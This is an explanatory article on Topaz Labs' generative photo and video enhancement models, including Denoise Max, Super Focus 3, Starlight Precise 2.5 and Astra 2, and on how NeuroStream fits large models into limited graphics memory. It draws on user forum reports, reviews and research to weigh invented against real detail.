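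Topaz Labs tested Denoise Max publicly for a week before the release. According to the announcement, Topaz Labs' *Denoise Max*, it runs on the same underlying model as Wonder 2 but keeps the picture at its original size, so a customer who wants a larger picture needs to use an upscaler afterwards. Denoise Max also sharpens soft areas automatically. Its developer page, Topaz Labs' *Denoise Max*, lists only one setting, strength, and lower values keep more of the original grain. In Topaz Labs' *Denoise Extreme*, the company tells developers to move to Denoise Max, which lacks Denoise Extreme's separate settings for sharpening and for blending in the original.

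One tester objected to this combination because they wanted to remove the noise behind a subject and sharpen the picture later, but Denoise Max had already sharpened it. On a night picture of a shipping container, the same tester found that it nearly erased a faint beam of light, smoothed the texture of the pavement and made the colours cooler. Lowering the strength from 0.72 to 0.46 reduced these faults but did not remove them, while the Normal model kept both the beam and the pavement texture. The comparison in Topaz Labs' *Denoise Max* suggests that a generative denoiser can invent detail and also lose real detail, such as a faint beam that is easy to mistake for noise.

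Small subjects caused the most trouble in the test. One user complained that a fox "has become a rat from hell", and another said the model still spoiled the lettering on sports uniforms. A third found that the model got a picture's text wrong at the original size but right after they enlarged the picture 1.429 times with Wonder 2. Someone replying in the thread recommended the same step for text and small objects. More pixels per letter can help the model render text, but enlarging adds no evidence about what the letters were, and Wonder 2 may already have guessed at them.

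Others were delighted with Denoise Max. The person who discovered the trick with text said it had rescued several photographs they were about to discard. In a picture taken at ISO 6400, it kept far more detail in a pulley and its wood than an older Topaz denoiser had. After the release, a photographer in *Feedback*, a forum thread about the company's old and new denoisers, was about to ask for a refund because the other models had turned a picture of the Milky Way to "blurry mush". They kept their subscription after trying Denoise Max, even though it took 80 minutes to process the picture on their own computer. They reported more detail than before, but did not check it against a cleaner photograph of the same stars.

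The beta test ended on 23 April, so these early reports predate both 1.5.0 and the hotfix. The faults in the fox and the container may not have changed, because the reports come from the cloud version and the hotfix improved the quality of the local one.

### RAW denoising, Adobe and DxO

Photographers who keep RAW files can also remove the noise before converting the file to an ordinary picture. In a RAW file, the random error in one pixel is largely independent of the error in the next. Conversion spreads these errors because it computes each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, and any noise reduction in the camera changes the pattern again. Software can therefore tell noise from real detail most easily in the RAW data.

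Topaz Photo has a separate tool for this, RAW Denoise, which also removes hot pixels (faulty pixels that show up as bright dots). It works on files from Bayer sensors, the common type with a grid of red, green and blue filters, but only if the user opens the RAW file directly.

Topaz Labs gives conflicting advice on combining RAW Denoise with Denoise Max. In the release notes, the company suggests adding Denoise Max on top of RAW Denoise, but a few lines later says Denoise Max can replace it. In the manual, the company warns that using the ordinary Denoise tool on RAW noise may cause artifacts. A cautious approach is to run RAW Denoise first and add Denoise Max only if the result is still too noisy or too soft.

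Adobe and DxO both offer RAW denoising based on machine learning. According to ExpertPhotography's *7 Best Noise Reduction Software for Photography in 2026*, Adobe's is a one-click tool built into the Lightroom editor, while DxO's DeepPRIME has sliders for brightness noise, dead pixels and detail. These tools can make mistakes too, but they start with better data than a denoiser that receives a JPEG. Denoise Max also works on JPEGs, which helps anyone who doesn't have the RAW file.

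Independent reviewers tend to favour DxO for the hardest RAW files. Finding the Universe's *Best Noise Reduction Software* ran the same six pictures through Topaz Photo, DxO PureRAW 6, ON1 NoNoise AI and Lightroom, and chose DxO for high-ISO wildlife and the toughest low-light files. Silent Peak Photo's *Best Noise Reduction Software 2026* ranked DxO first, ON1 second, Topaz third and Lightroom fourth, but it tested Topaz Photo AI, Topaz Photo's predecessor. ExpertPhotography named Lightroom best overall, DxO PhotoLab best for RAW files and Topaz Photo best dedicated denoiser. An earlier comparison, Fstoppers' *Pixel Perfect or Problematic?*, found Adobe's tool good and convenient but consistently behind the leading specialist program.

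These verdicts cover whole programs, and Topaz Photo contains several denoisers, so they don't establish how Denoise Max compares with DeepPRIME. Some video reviewers have compared the two directly. In *Discussion*, a forum thread about such videos, a Topaz Labs employee replied that one reviewer had used incorrect workflows and that a blue tint in the results was not normal. A customer responded to the critical reviews with a crop from a photo taken at ISO 204,800 that Denoise Max had cleaned well. Another customer noticed that most reviewers test denoisers on birds, because feathers show fine detail next to a smooth background. That makes differences easy to see, but a viewer is much less likely to notice a wrong feather than a wrong tooth or eye.

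Photographers may be able to use Adobe and Topaz Labs together. Adobe's *Enhance photos using generative AI* describes a Topaz-powered sharpening tool in Lightroom, with an option to also apply Topaz denoising.

### Super Focus 3

Super Focus 3 is a generative sharpening model for pictures that are too blurred for ordinary sharpening. Topaz Labs says versions 1 and 2 could produce impressively sharp results, but these often looked artificial, with smooth textures and harsh lines. Customers had made the same complaint. In *Feedback*, a forum thread on Super Focus results, one described plastic-looking faces and severe colour distortion, which got worse the blurrier the picture was. Topaz Labs says version 3 handles hair, skin and natural textures much better.

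The model is meant to change only the blurred parts of a picture, but Topaz Labs says on its product page that it leaves blurred backgrounds alone. Portrait photographers often blur backgrounds on purpose, so the model has to distinguish deliberate blur from accidental blur. The company doesn't explain how it does this. A photo with a sharp background and a blurred face would be a good test. Developers who use Super Focus 3 can limit enhancements to the foreground or the background.

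Desktop users can choose by hand which areas to change. According to Topaz Labs' manual, *Super Focus*, the program renders the whole picture, then the user paints over those areas and adjusts the strength. The company recommends selecting only what needs recovery and running Super Focus before any other enhancement except RAW Denoise.

For severe blur, a setting called Focus Boost shrinks the picture before the model processes it. If an out-of-focus point of light covers 40 pixels, shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width reduces the spot to 10 pixels, which is a much milder blur. Topaz Labs' *Topaz Photo AI v3.3.0* reports that this greatly improved the recovery of focus in the company's testing. Shrinking also discards fine detail in any part of the picture that was already sharp, so careful selection matters more. The setting isn't available for small pictures.

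Topaz Labs says customers can safely run Super Focus 3 several times because it is designed not to oversharpen, and that each pass "recovers additional detail" without halos. The claim about recovering detail is doubtful, because a second pass starts from the output of the first and has no new information about the scene. Avoiding halos makes the image look better but doesn't make it more accurate. A second pass may improve on the first result, but it cannot distinguish eyelashes the camera recorded from those the first pass invented, and it may sharpen both.

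### Choosing a model for four files

A sharp 24-megapixel photograph, 6,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high, is large enough for a 20-inch-wide print at 300 pixels per inch, a common print standard, so at that size it's best to use no model. For a 40-inch-wide print, High Fidelity 3 at 2× is the natural choice, because the file is well above 6 megapixels and has real texture to preserve. Wonder 3 would have little to repair. Given the complaints about smoothing, it makes sense to start High Fidelity 3 at a strength of 50 or below and compare a small area with a plain enlargement.

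A noisy high-ISO file needs a different tool, because High Fidelity 3 would keep the noise and enlarge it. A photographer who has the RAW file should denoise it first in Topaz Photo, Lightroom or DxO. For a JPEG, Topaz Labs recommends starting with Normal and moving up only if noise remains. Denoise Max is worth trying when the milder models leave faces or fabric soft. The photographer should then compare faint lights, small lettering and distant faces with the noisy original.

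The main problem in an out-of-focus portrait is blur, rather than noise or size. Ordinary sharpening is enough for a slight focus error. If the eyes are smeared, Super Focus 3 is the right model, with the selection limited to the face and Focus Boost turned on if the file is large enough. One pass is a sensible limit for a portrait. Someone who knows the sitter should check the likeness, or compare the result with a sharp photograph from the same day.

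A scan 600 pixels wide and 400 high has only 0.24 megapixels, a twenty-fifth of the recommended minimum for High Fidelity 3. It probably combines blur, noise and compression, which Wonder 3 is designed to handle. At 4×, it grows to 2,400 by 1,600 pixels, enough for an 8-inch print, but the scan has values for only one in 16 of those pixels. Sun recommended High for small, noisy pictures, but the later finding about lost detail makes it worth running Medium too and comparing the results. Where they differ on a face or a word, the scan probably doesn't have enough detail to show which is right. If the original print still exists, scanning it again at a higher resolution may work better. Wonder 3 is being phased out, as Topaz Labs' *Wonder 3* now directs developers to version 3.5.

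## The two video models

### Why video is harder than still pictures

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, usually 24 to 60 per second. Running an image model such as Wonder 3 on each frame separately would make the video flicker. For example, if a diffusion model chose separately for every frame whether the block had a dark top or a dark bottom, the edge would flip about 12 times a second at 24 frames per second. Each frame might look good when paused, but people who wouldn't notice a wrong blade of grass in a photograph will notice when all the blades in a lawn change from one frame to the next.

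Temporal consistency means that detail stays steady between frames. It does not guarantee fidelity, because a wrong number plate can stay the same throughout a clip. A steady wrong plate is also more convincing than one that flickers, because viewers can see from the flicker that something is wrong.

Video contains more evidence than a still. When a camera averages each 2×2 block into one pixel, it leaves one measurement for four unknown values. If the camera moves very slightly, each pixel in the next frame averages a different set of four. Four frames with the right shifts contain as many measurements as a picture of twice the width and height has pixels. Noise, compression and moving subjects make real clips much less informative, but software that combines frames can recover some detail that it would have to invent in a still.

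Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *One-Step Diffusion for Detail-Rich and Temporally Consistent Video Super-Resolution* that a model that generates rich texture tends to generate it differently in each frame, and that training it to suppress those differences tends to suppress the texture too. They therefore train for consistency and detail separately. One set of extra weights learns to keep the picture steady. They then freeze that set while a second one learns to add fine detail, and alternate between the two. For each frame, their program also shifts the previous frame to allow for movement and adds information only from the places that match best.

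*VideoGigaGAN* (Xu, 2025) describes the same trade-off in a model that uses adversarial training instead of diffusion, so the random noise that diffusion models start from is not the only cause.

### Groups of frames, and the joins between them

Some video models pass information forward from one frame to the next, which is fast but lets errors build up. Others process several neighbouring frames together. SeedVR2, the one-step model by Wang and colleagues, removes noise from a whole group of frames at once, so each detail is consistent within the group. The same detail may look different in the next group, and the viewer then sees a jump between the two.

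Larger groups mean fewer joins. AInVFX's *SeedVR2 v2.5*, a guide to running that model on ordinary graphics cards, gives the example of a 120-frame shot, which lasts five seconds at 24 frames per second. Groups of five frames divide the shot into 24 groups with 23 joins, or almost five per second. Groups of 21 frames reduce that to five joins in the whole shot. A single group of 121 frames holds the whole shot and gives the best quality, but AInVFX recommends at least 24 GB of VRAM for it.

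A program can also overlap neighbouring groups and fade from one version to the other over the frames they share. The two versions still differ, so the detail blurs briefly instead of jumping. Halfway through a fade between the two opposite edges, for example, the block is flat grey. Customers on Topaz Labs' forum disagreed about whether this is enough. One used SeedVR2 with groups of 63 frames and an overlap of 10 and saw no jumps. Another said overlap only made the jumps less obvious, and suggested making each group a whole scene and blending only where a scene is too long for one group.

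Overlap adds processing time because the program processes the shared frames twice. With groups of 63 frames and an overlap of 10, each group adds 53 new frames, so the work increases by about 19 percent. With groups of 30, the same overlap would increase the work by 50 percent, because smaller groups create more joins.

They also limit how much footage the model can use as evidence. In *Starlight in Topaz Video 1.0.2*, a forum thread about an earlier Topaz Labs video model, Starlight Mini, a customer described an old camcorder clip in which the glasses of a person walking towards the camera vanish and return several times. A reply explained that the model analyses a limited number of frames, which cover twice as much time at 25 frames per second as at the clip's 50. Another reply, apparently from the company, said the model can remove glasses whose frame isn't consistently visible. A model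 can use a clear view of the glasses to correct an unclear one a second later only if it processes both seconds together.

### From Project Starlight to Starlight Precise 2.5

Starlight Precise 2.5 belongs to a line that began in February 2025 with Project Starlight. Notebookcheck's *Topaz Labs adds Project Starlight AI video upscaling technology* (2025) reprinted the press release, in which Topaz Labs called Project Starlight the first diffusion model for video enhancement. Researchers had already published several, such as Upscale-A-Video in 2023, so the claim can only be true of commercial products. Eric Yang also said the model "fully solves temporal consistency", but customers' experience with its successors doesn't support that.

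The first version ran only in the cloud and had no settings. The company said in the forum thread *Question about Project Starlight Results* that this was deliberate, but that it was looking at giving users more control. A customer complained in *Plans to Improve Starlight (Cloud) Quality and Artifacts* that the cloud model made results unusable by filling dark screens with floating "stars" and particles. The company replied that it planned improvements and might create new variants.

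Starlight Mini, released in May 2025, was the first variant for customers' own computers. Photo Rumors' *Topaz Labs released Video AI version 7* (2025) recommended it for low-resolution, heavily blurred or compressed clips. Topaz Labs later added Starlight Sharp, Fast and HQ to the desktop program. It developed the Precise models separately in the Astra web application and released version 2 there in December 2025 with *The Realism Update* (2025).

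The purpose of the Precise models changed between versions. Topaz Labs' *Release — 3.26.2026* (2026) describes Precise 1 as a model for restoring footage "once considered impossible", but Precise 2 as one that brings realism to AI-generated video. Precise 2.5 continues the focus on AI-generated video. It became the fifth Starlight model in the desktop program when the company added it in April 2026.

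### What Starlight Precise 2.5 is for

AI-generated video often looks soft or plastic, and Starlight Precise 2.5 should correct this without changing what the clip shows. According to Topaz Labs' page *Starlight Precise 2.5*, the clip should already have strong composition and structure. The model would presumably sharpen an error such as a six-fingered hand without fixing it.

The company also recommends the model for archive material with enough visual information, such as digital video from the 2000s onwards. It claims the main improvements over version 2 are more natural faces, better fabrics and other materials, and clearer text, labels and logos. It also says the model greatly reduces flicker in small textures.

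The 4K limit applies whichever enlargement the user chooses. A 1080p clip reaches 4K at 2×, so choosing 3× or 4× adds no resolution. If a clip is already in 4K, the model can only improve the picture at its existing size.

Topaz Labs lists several weak cases:

- Heavy motion blur may come out as texture. A fast-moving sleeve, for example, could acquire a pattern.
- For clips below 480p or in very poor condition, the company recommends Starlight Mini instead.
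- Interlaced video, an older television format in which each frame combines two half-pictures taken at different moments, needs conversion first.
- Text that is too small, blurry or inconsistent may turn into a texture or pattern.

The desktop version has no working preview for this model, so the company tells customers to export a few seconds as a test. Customers also can't combine the model with other filters in the same pass.

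Topaz Labs has not explained how the model works beyond calling it a diffusion model. In the forum thread *Topaz Video 1.7.0*, a customer posted an error log from version 2.6, which the company built on 2.5. A diffusion transformer and a sampler, the part of the program that takes the denoising steps, appear in the log. Elsewhere in the thread, a customer who had examined the program's files concluded that the Starlight Precise models are a refined version of SeedVR2, partly because all six of SeedVR2's colour-correction settings were still there. Topaz Labs has not confirmed this. If it's true, the research on SeedVR2 probably describes much of the model's design and its tendency to generate too much detail when the input is only lightly degraded.

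### Users on Starlight Precise 2.5

Many customers were enthusiastic about Precise 2.5. One wrote on Topaz Labs' forum that it was "vastly superior" to the earlier Starlight models. Another, who had been dissatisfied with an attempt to improve a 360p music video two weeks earlier, wrote there that adding Precise 2.5 had made the results outstanding. That customer ran Starlight Mini first and used Precise 2.5 twice in a chain of four passes, so the improvement isn't due to one model alone. A customer in *Topaz Video 1.6.0* praised its work on faces in AI-generated footage, the use Topaz Labs most recommends.

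Lettering also improved, though not in every case. Users had complained that Starlight Mini turned words into "alien fonts". In one customer's comparison on Topaz Labs' forum, Mini spoiled an "Access all areas" logo that Precise 2.5 handled well. The same customer warned against running Mini first to clean up noise, because Mini had changed an F into a P, so that a line of text ended in "pree", and Precise 2.5 had then sharpened the wrong word. Another customer found that very small text and numbers were still correct in some frames and garbled in others as the background shifted.

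The most common serious complaint was about jumps in the picture. A customer who praised the detail wrote on Topaz Labs' forum that vegetation in a steady shot changed slightly every few seconds, and compared this with SeedVR2. Another saw the same changes in output from the company's servers, so the problem wasn't limited to the local version. Estimates of the interval between jumps included 25 and 30 frames, or roughly a second. One would expect this pattern from processing frames in groups with little or no overlap, although Topaz Labs hasn't published the group size.

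One customer described a laborious remedy on Topaz Labs' forum. They made four copies of the clip, cut 5, 10, 15 and 20 frames from their beginnings, and rendered all five versions. They then aligned the results and layered them at opacities of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 percent, which gives each version an equal share of the final picture. If the model works in groups of 25 frames, the joins between groups fall at different moments in each version, so only one version changes at each join and the jump is about a fifth as strong.

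The customer also noticed smoother skin and less exaggerated detail. The two-edge example may explain this. A single sharp guess has an average squared error of 5,000, while the average of five independent guesses has an error of 3,000, close to the minimum of 2,500. Real renders of the same clip are not independent, so the gain in accuracy is probably smaller. The method still moves the picture from one sharp guess towards the blurrier, safer average, but it requires rendering everything five times.

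Fast movement caused ghosting, a related fault in which a moving object leaves a faint double image. In *Topaz Video 1.6.0*, a customer who studied the frames found that about one in four was sharp. When someone asked whether the company could fix ghosting, an apparent staff member replied on Topaz Labs' forum that the research team knew about it and was trying to reproduce it with several sources. Topaz Labs said version 2.6, released in August 2026, resolved "a key flicker bug". In a response to Topaz Labs' *Topaz Video 1.7.0*, a customer who tried a difficult clip in version 2.6 wrote that the picture was slightly softer but "far better" in consistency, a trade-off that Sun and colleagues also describe.

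Several customers also said the model "burned in" noise instead of removing it, making faces look dirty. One reported in *Starlight Precise 2.5 slow?* that a five o'clock shadow could turn into "a bad case of acne". The same customer thought the model greatly improved blurry sources, such as a poor transfer of an old film noir, but often harmed good footage.

The thread began with a much angrier complaint from a customer who had spent three days and 16 hours on an ordinary 37-minute 1080p video and got a "frozen mess" with frames that looked nothing like the original. The company replied that Precise 2.5 might be overcorrecting, which can happen with HD footage. In the customer's screenshots, the background was noticeably sharper, but the model had trouble with the moving face and hair and seemed to be forcing facial detail back in. The company recommended trying other models and testing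 a short clip. Another customer suspected that the original file was faulty, which could explain the freezing but not the altered faces.

Some bad results have causes other than the model. In *1.6.0*, a customer's local output was covered in a snow-like texture, while the cloud produced a clean picture from the same clip. Company staff processed the files on another computer without the fault. Too little system memory is probably the cause, since at least three customers who reported the fault had less than the required 32 GB.

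### Astra 2 and its controls

Astra 2 is for people who want detail that the source doesn't contain. Topaz Labs recommends it for stylised and AI-generated clips, and for wide shots and large scenes where the model can "creatively" infer detail. According to the guide from ComfyUI, a program for building AI image and video workflows, Astra 2 can add plausible new texture where the source is soft, so the clip looks richer as well as bigger.

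Adding invented detail to an AI-generated clip can be reasonable. If the clip shows a forest, no camera recorded it, so new leaves can't misrepresent a real tree as they could in camera footage. The model can still spoil the clip by changing a character's face or the style of a drawing in ways the maker didn't want.

Developers have four controls, with ranges listed in *Topaz Upscale Video Creative*, a page for developers who use the model through the hosting service fal.

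| Control | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0 to 1, default 0.5 | 0 stays faithful to the source, 1 invents the most new detail and texture |
| Realism | 0 to 1 | Higher values push new detail towards a photographic look |
| Sharpness | 0 to 1 | 0 softens, 0.5 changes nothing, 1 sharpens |
| Prompt | Optional text | Guides what kind of detail the model generates |

Creativity defaults to the middle of its scale, so a developer who wants a cautious result has to lower it. Realism serves a different purpose from low creativity, since a drawn face with photographic pores would be more realistic but less like the source.

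According to fal's page, the sharpness control sets the sharpness of the output, but Topaz Labs calls it "pre-enhance sharpness", which suggests that the program blurs or sharpens the clip before the model processes it. If so, a low value would soften the result and also remove some of the source's detail, so the model may add more detail that was never in the clip.

According to ComfyUI, the prompt works best as a description of the scene, not a list of instructions. It can help settle what ambiguous pixels show. If a patch of green speckle could be moss or wool, mentioning a woollen jumper makes wool more likely. The prompt adds information if the user knows what the scene contains, as someone who generated the clip usually does. If the user is guessing, the model renders the guess in sharp, convincing detail.

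Using a prompt also limits the clip to 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames per second. Without one, the limit is 9,000 frames, or five minutes. The Astra web application has simpler sliders. Build Fast with AI's *Topaz Astra 2* reports that creativity and sharpness each range from 1 to 5.

Astra 1 offered much less control than Astra 2. When the application launched in 2025, the software listing site Product Hunt described a Creative mode with two levels, Subtle and Bold, and a Precise mode for restoring and refining. Developers could choose low, middle or high creativity and send at most 450 frames, according to Topaz Labs' *Astra Creative*. Topaz Labs' *Astra 1* lists separate creativity, realism, sharpness and prompt controls as the additions in Astra 2, which also costs less per frame. The company doesn't say whether Astra 2's underlying network is new.

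There is little independent evidence on how well Astra 2's controls work. Customers have posted far less about Astra 2 than about Starlight Precise 2.5. The blog Build Fast with AI called it the "missing final step" for people who make films with AI video generators, but this was a recommendation rather than a test result. In October 2026, a customer asked on Topaz Labs' forum why Creative and Precise renders were stuck at 90 percent, which concerns the service rather than picture quality.

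### A distant crowd

The difference between faithful and creative upscaling is easiest to see in a shot that leaves a lot open. Suppose a 1080p clip shows a crowd across a stadium, and each face is 10 pixels high and 8 wide. In 4K, the same face is 20 pixels high and 16 wide, so the software has to produce 320 pixels from 80. An eye in the original covers one or two pixels. Applied to this clip, Topaz Labs' descriptions of the two models come to roughly this:

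| Part of the clip | Starlight Precise 2.5 | Astra 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and position of people | Should not change | Should stay close at low creativity, may change at high |
| Clothes | May gain the texture of cloth, but should keep their colour and cut | May gain new folds, patterns or details |
| Faces | May become clearer, but should not become different people | May gain new features and a new identity |
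| Lettering on a banner | Should become clearer if it is legible, but may turn into a pattern if it isn't | May change into new shapes |
| Empty seats and grass | May become sharper and less plastic | May gain texture and objects that were not there |

The row on faces is the hardest for Starlight Precise 2.5 to satisfy. Thousands of different people would look the same at 10 pixels high, and the model can't determine which of them was in the stadium. It can leave the face soft or draw one that fits the pixels, in which case the eyes and mouth are as invented as anything Astra 2 adds. Other frames may help a little as the person moves, but not if the face is equally small throughout the shot.

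A faithful model can preserve anything large enough to leave a clear trace in the source, such as how many people there are, where they sit, who is wearing red and who raises an arm. Its output should show a scene that could have produced the source file, whereas a creative model's output may not. Anyone can check this roughly by shrinking the 4K output back to 1080p and switching between it and the original. If a spectator appears or a shirt changes colour, the model has departed from the source. If nothing visible changes, the large features are probably accurate, but the faces may still be wrong.

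### Does the line between them hold?

Topaz Labs has distinguished sharply between its desktop video program and Astra. In *Topaz Video AI and Astra*, a forum thread, a customer who prepares video for television asked whether the desktop program had a creative model. The company replied that it had none that used generative AI "to create new content", and that this was the focus of Astra. But the program had included Starlight Mini, a diffusion model, since before Astra's launch. Notebookcheck had explained the purpose of the first Starlight using the example of a cat's whiskers, which the model can add to a low-resolution video that lacks them because it has learned that cats have whiskers. Even though cats have whiskers, adding them to a video that lacks them creates new content.

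The settings overlap as well. Topaz Labs' developer page lists a "creativity" option for Starlight Precise 2.5 with low, middle and high levels, the same three that Astra 1 had. Astra 2 should stay faithful to the source when creativity is at zero. A developer could therefore run Precise 2.5, the faithful model, at high creativity and Astra 2, the creative one, at zero, and it isn't obvious which output would be closer to the source. One customer on the forum asked whether Precise 2.5 and Astra 2 were the same model.

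Both models can invent detail, but they differ in what they are meant to do and how far they usually depart from the source. Topaz warns that Astra models can change objects and identity, and it presents that freedom as the reason to use them. When Starlight Precise 2.5 turns stubble into acne, customers report a fault and the company treats it as one. Starlight Precise 2.5 is the safer of the two for real footage, but its output also needs to be compared with the source, especially where faces are small, text is blurred or something moves fast.

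## Running large models on an ordinary computer

### What fills the memory

A model's weights take up the same amount of VRAM for every picture. Seven billion weights at two bytes each need 14 GB, but model names give only a rough count. The larger version of SeedVR2, the open model by Wang and colleagues, is called "7B" but has 8.24 billion weights, as the developer lvladikov points out in *SeedVR2-1.4B*, and needs 16.5 GB for them. A card sold as 16 GB holds about 17.2 GB, so the weights fit but leave almost no room for anything else.

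A 24-megapixel photograph with three colour values per pixel, at two bytes each, takes up only about 0.14 GB of memory. A neural network needs much more memory to process it because it calculates many more than three values per pixel. A layer that stores 128 values per pixel, also at two bytes each, needs about 6 GB for the same photograph, and about 25 GB once the photograph has doubled in width and height.

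Some intermediate results grow even faster. SeedVR2 works on a compressed copy of the picture, which a smaller network called a VAE (variational autoencoder) produces and later expands. The VAE compares every position in the compressed copy with every other. According to lvladikov, a 512 by 512 pixel square has 4,096 positions and needs 16.8 million comparisons, while a 2,048 by 2,048 square has 65,536 positions and needs 4.3 billion. Storing the results at two bytes each takes 34 MB for the smaller square and 8.6 GB for the larger one, so a graphics card that easily handles a small picture may fail on a large one.

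### Fitting a large model into a small card

A program needs only some of a model's weights at a time. The 7B version of SeedVR2 has 36 blocks, which the program runs in order. If the program keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies one block at a time to the graphics card, the card needs room for about 0.46 GB of weights instead of 16.5 GB. The output stays the same because the card does the same arithmetic in the same order.

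The drawback is that the weights must be copied to the card each time the model goes through its blocks. If the connection to the card carries 25 GB per second, copying 16.5 GB takes about two thirds of a second. SeedVR2 enhances a picture in a single step, so it goes through its blocks once and the delay hardly matters. A diffusion model of the same size with 50 steps would have to copy all 16.5 GB 50 times, which adds 33 seconds. Programs can reduce the delay by copying the next block while the card processes the current one. But the main memory now has to hold the weights, and a computer with too little of it must keep reading them from disk, which is much slower.

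Another method is to store each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values and an 8-bit number only 256. Rounding the weights changes the output slightly, but networks often work almost as well. In *SeedVR2_comfyUI*, the developer numz offers the 7B model at 16.5 GB in 16-bit form and 8.24 GB in 8-bit. *SeedVR2 — Quantized Model Mirror*, another collection of converted files, lists a 4-bit copy of the same model at 4.64 GB. The total saving is smaller than these file sizes suggest, because the picture and intermediate results also take up memory. Nvidia reported that rounding the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 8 bits cut the image generator's VRAM use, normally over 18 GB, by 40 percent.

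Tiling reduces the size of the intermediate results. The program cuts the picture into overlapping squares, processes them one by one and blends the edges. In lvladikov's example, the VAE expands an enlarged picture in about 40 tiles and does 1.78 times as much of its main work as it would without tiling, because it calculates the overlaps more than once. Lower quality may be a bigger drawback, because a model that processes only one tile at a time can't use the rest of the picture to interpret an ambiguous patch.

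A program can also remove each network from the card once it finishes, so the main network and the VAE are never on it at the same time. AInVFX, which develops an open tool for SeedVR2, combines this with all the methods above. It says the 7B model, which used to need 24 GB of VRAM, now runs on cards with 8 GB, mainly because of low-precision weights.

The last option is a smaller model. lvladikov trained a version of SeedVR2 with six blocks and 1.44 billion weights to imitate the original. When enlarging a picture from 512 to 2,048 pixels wide on a Mac, it needed at most 4.6 GB of memory, compared with 14 to 16 GB for the original, but it lost some fine detail.

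### What NeuroStream does

Topaz Labs introduced NeuroStream on 10 March 2026, seven weeks before the release. In the announcement, Topaz Labs (2026) said the method achieves its saving of up to 95 percent "without sacrificing performance, speed, or output quality". Dallas Innovates' *North Texas' Topaz Labs Teams With NVIDIA to Cut the Cloud Out* includes the company's example of an unnamed large model whose needs fall from 56 GB to 2.8 GB.

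Eric Yang wrote on LinkedIn that Wonder 2, the first model to use NeuroStream, normally needs about 30 GB of memory but runs in 6 GB with NeuroStream. He reported "identical results" and a 2 to 8 percent loss of speed in the company's own tests. The memory reduction for Wonder 2 is about 80 percent, so "up to 95 percent" is evidently a best case.

The saving on Starlight Precise 2.5 is probably even smaller. An apparent staff member wrote on Topaz Labs' forum that the model needs 12 GB "even with the Neuroserver". A 95 percent cut to 12 GB would mean the model originally needed 240 GB, which is hard to believe for a model of this kind.

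Topaz Labs has not disclosed which methods NeuroStream uses. Xiaoyu Wang, who leads the company's AI work, said only that it analyses the hardware and "applies adaptive optimizations", as Dallas Innovates reported. There are a few clues, however:

- The error log from Wonder 2 names a file with 7 billion weights in 16-bit form. On that computer, at least, the program apparently did not rely on low-precision weights.
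- If those weights take 14 to 16.5 GB, about half of Yang's 30 GB must be the picture, intermediate results and smaller networks. Loading the weights in blocks would not be enough to get down to 6 GB, so NeuroStream must also shrink the rest, perhaps by tiling.
- A customer with a 12 GB card watched Super Focus 3 fill 99 percent of the VRAM, drop to 14, rise to 50 and return to 99. The customer asked on Topaz Labs' forum whether loading the model "over and over again" was a bug or a feature. A program that loads and unloads parts of a model would produce this pattern, but so would one that runs out of memory and starts again.

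Yang's claim of "identical results" would be consistent with a method that loads the weights in blocks. The claim doesn't apply to every model, because Topaz Labs says the local version of Starlight Precise 2.5 differs slightly from the cloud version "in order to fit on the desktop". The company doesn't say whether it rounded the weights, removed some of them or changed something else.

### Which computers can run the models

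In March, Topaz Labs said that NeuroStream would let a large video model run on every GeForce RTX card, Nvidia's consumer range. But Starlight Precise 2.5, the first large video model it released with NeuroStream, required 12 GB of VRAM and a card with "compute capability 8.9", Nvidia's label for the RTX 40 generation. Some owners of RTX 30 cards got the model to run anyway, but the company told them on its forum that it could not guarantee that it would work.

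The image models run on more computers, as Wonder 3, Denoise Max and Super Focus 3 work on Nvidia cards, AMD cards and Macs with Apple's own chips. Owners of Intel Macs or Intel graphics cards have to use the cloud. According to Topaz Labs' *System Requirements*, Wonder 3's minimum of 8 GB of graphics memory on Windows applies to generative models in general. They may also work with 6 GB, the figure Yang gave for Wonder 2, but the company warns that they will be slow and that it won't provide support. Topaz Photo also needs 16 GB of main memory and 60 GB of disk space on Windows. A good gaming laptop meets these requirements, unlike a basic office computer.

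AMD had worked with Topaz Labs on an earlier Starlight model. In *Topaz Labs brings generative AI video enhancement to AMD Radeon GPUs*, Chowdhury, Katz and colleagues report that AMD's tools made the model up to 3.3 times as fast and greatly reduced its memory use. But the footnotes to this claim describe tests of image generation with Stable Diffusion models, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the tools speed up video enhancement. After the April update, a customer complained on Topaz Labs' forum that Starlight still did not work on their AMD card.

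### How long local rendering takes

NeuroStream lets a model run on a smaller card, but running a large model still takes a lot of computation. After the April release, a customer reported on Topaz Labs' forum that each step of an edit had taken 25 minutes, including one that used Denoise Max. Another said the new models took a very long time to load, while Wonder 2 was quick. Staff explained that the first run includes downloading and unpacking the model, which makes the program's time estimates unreliable. A customer replied that the estimates were still far too low after several runs.

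Video is much slower. A customer using Starlight Precise 2.5 to enlarge a clip from 1080p to 4K on an RTX 5090, then Nvidia's fastest consumer card, got 0.1 to 0.2 frames per second and expected the job to take about 17 hours. In that time, the card could process roughly four to eight and a half minutes of video shot at 24 frames per second. The customer who spent three days and 16 hours on a 37-minute video got about the same speed. Someone with an older card, the RTX 4090, reported 0.6 frames per second on the forum, presumably with a smaller output or different settings. At that speed, a minute of video still takes 40 minutes to process.

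That customer blamed the software, arguing from another user's findings that Neuroserver treated new cards like older ones and calculated with 16-bit numbers, when 8-bit numbers would nearly double the speed. Someone replied that switching to 8-bit numbers would exclude the many customers with RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards, which lack fast 8-bit arithmetic of this type. The company could offer both versions, but would have to test and maintain each one.

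Topaz Labs' *The Speed Update* (2026) introduced NeuroStream 2 on 14 May to make the models faster. The company promised that images would take a quarter to half the time and that video would be at least 20 percent faster. On a computer with an RTX 4070 Ti and 12 GB of VRAM, a Starlight Precise 2.5 job fell from 30 minutes to 14. The promised minimum would have cut it only to about 25 minutes, so not every clip is likely to speed up this much. The company did not give the clip's length or resolution.

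Wang said that waiting times had fallen "from minutes to seconds". That may be true of small pictures on fast graphics cards, but a 25-minute render would still take between 6 and 13 minutes at two to four times the speed.

The same update extended local support for Mac and AMD users. On 12 June, Topaz Labs' *Announcing 2X faster results on Mac* (2026) reported that Wonder 2, Denoise Max, Super Focus 3 and Face Recovery 3, a newer model for faces, now ran 1.7 to 2 times as fast on Macs as before. The announcement did not include Wonder 3. All of these figures come from the company.

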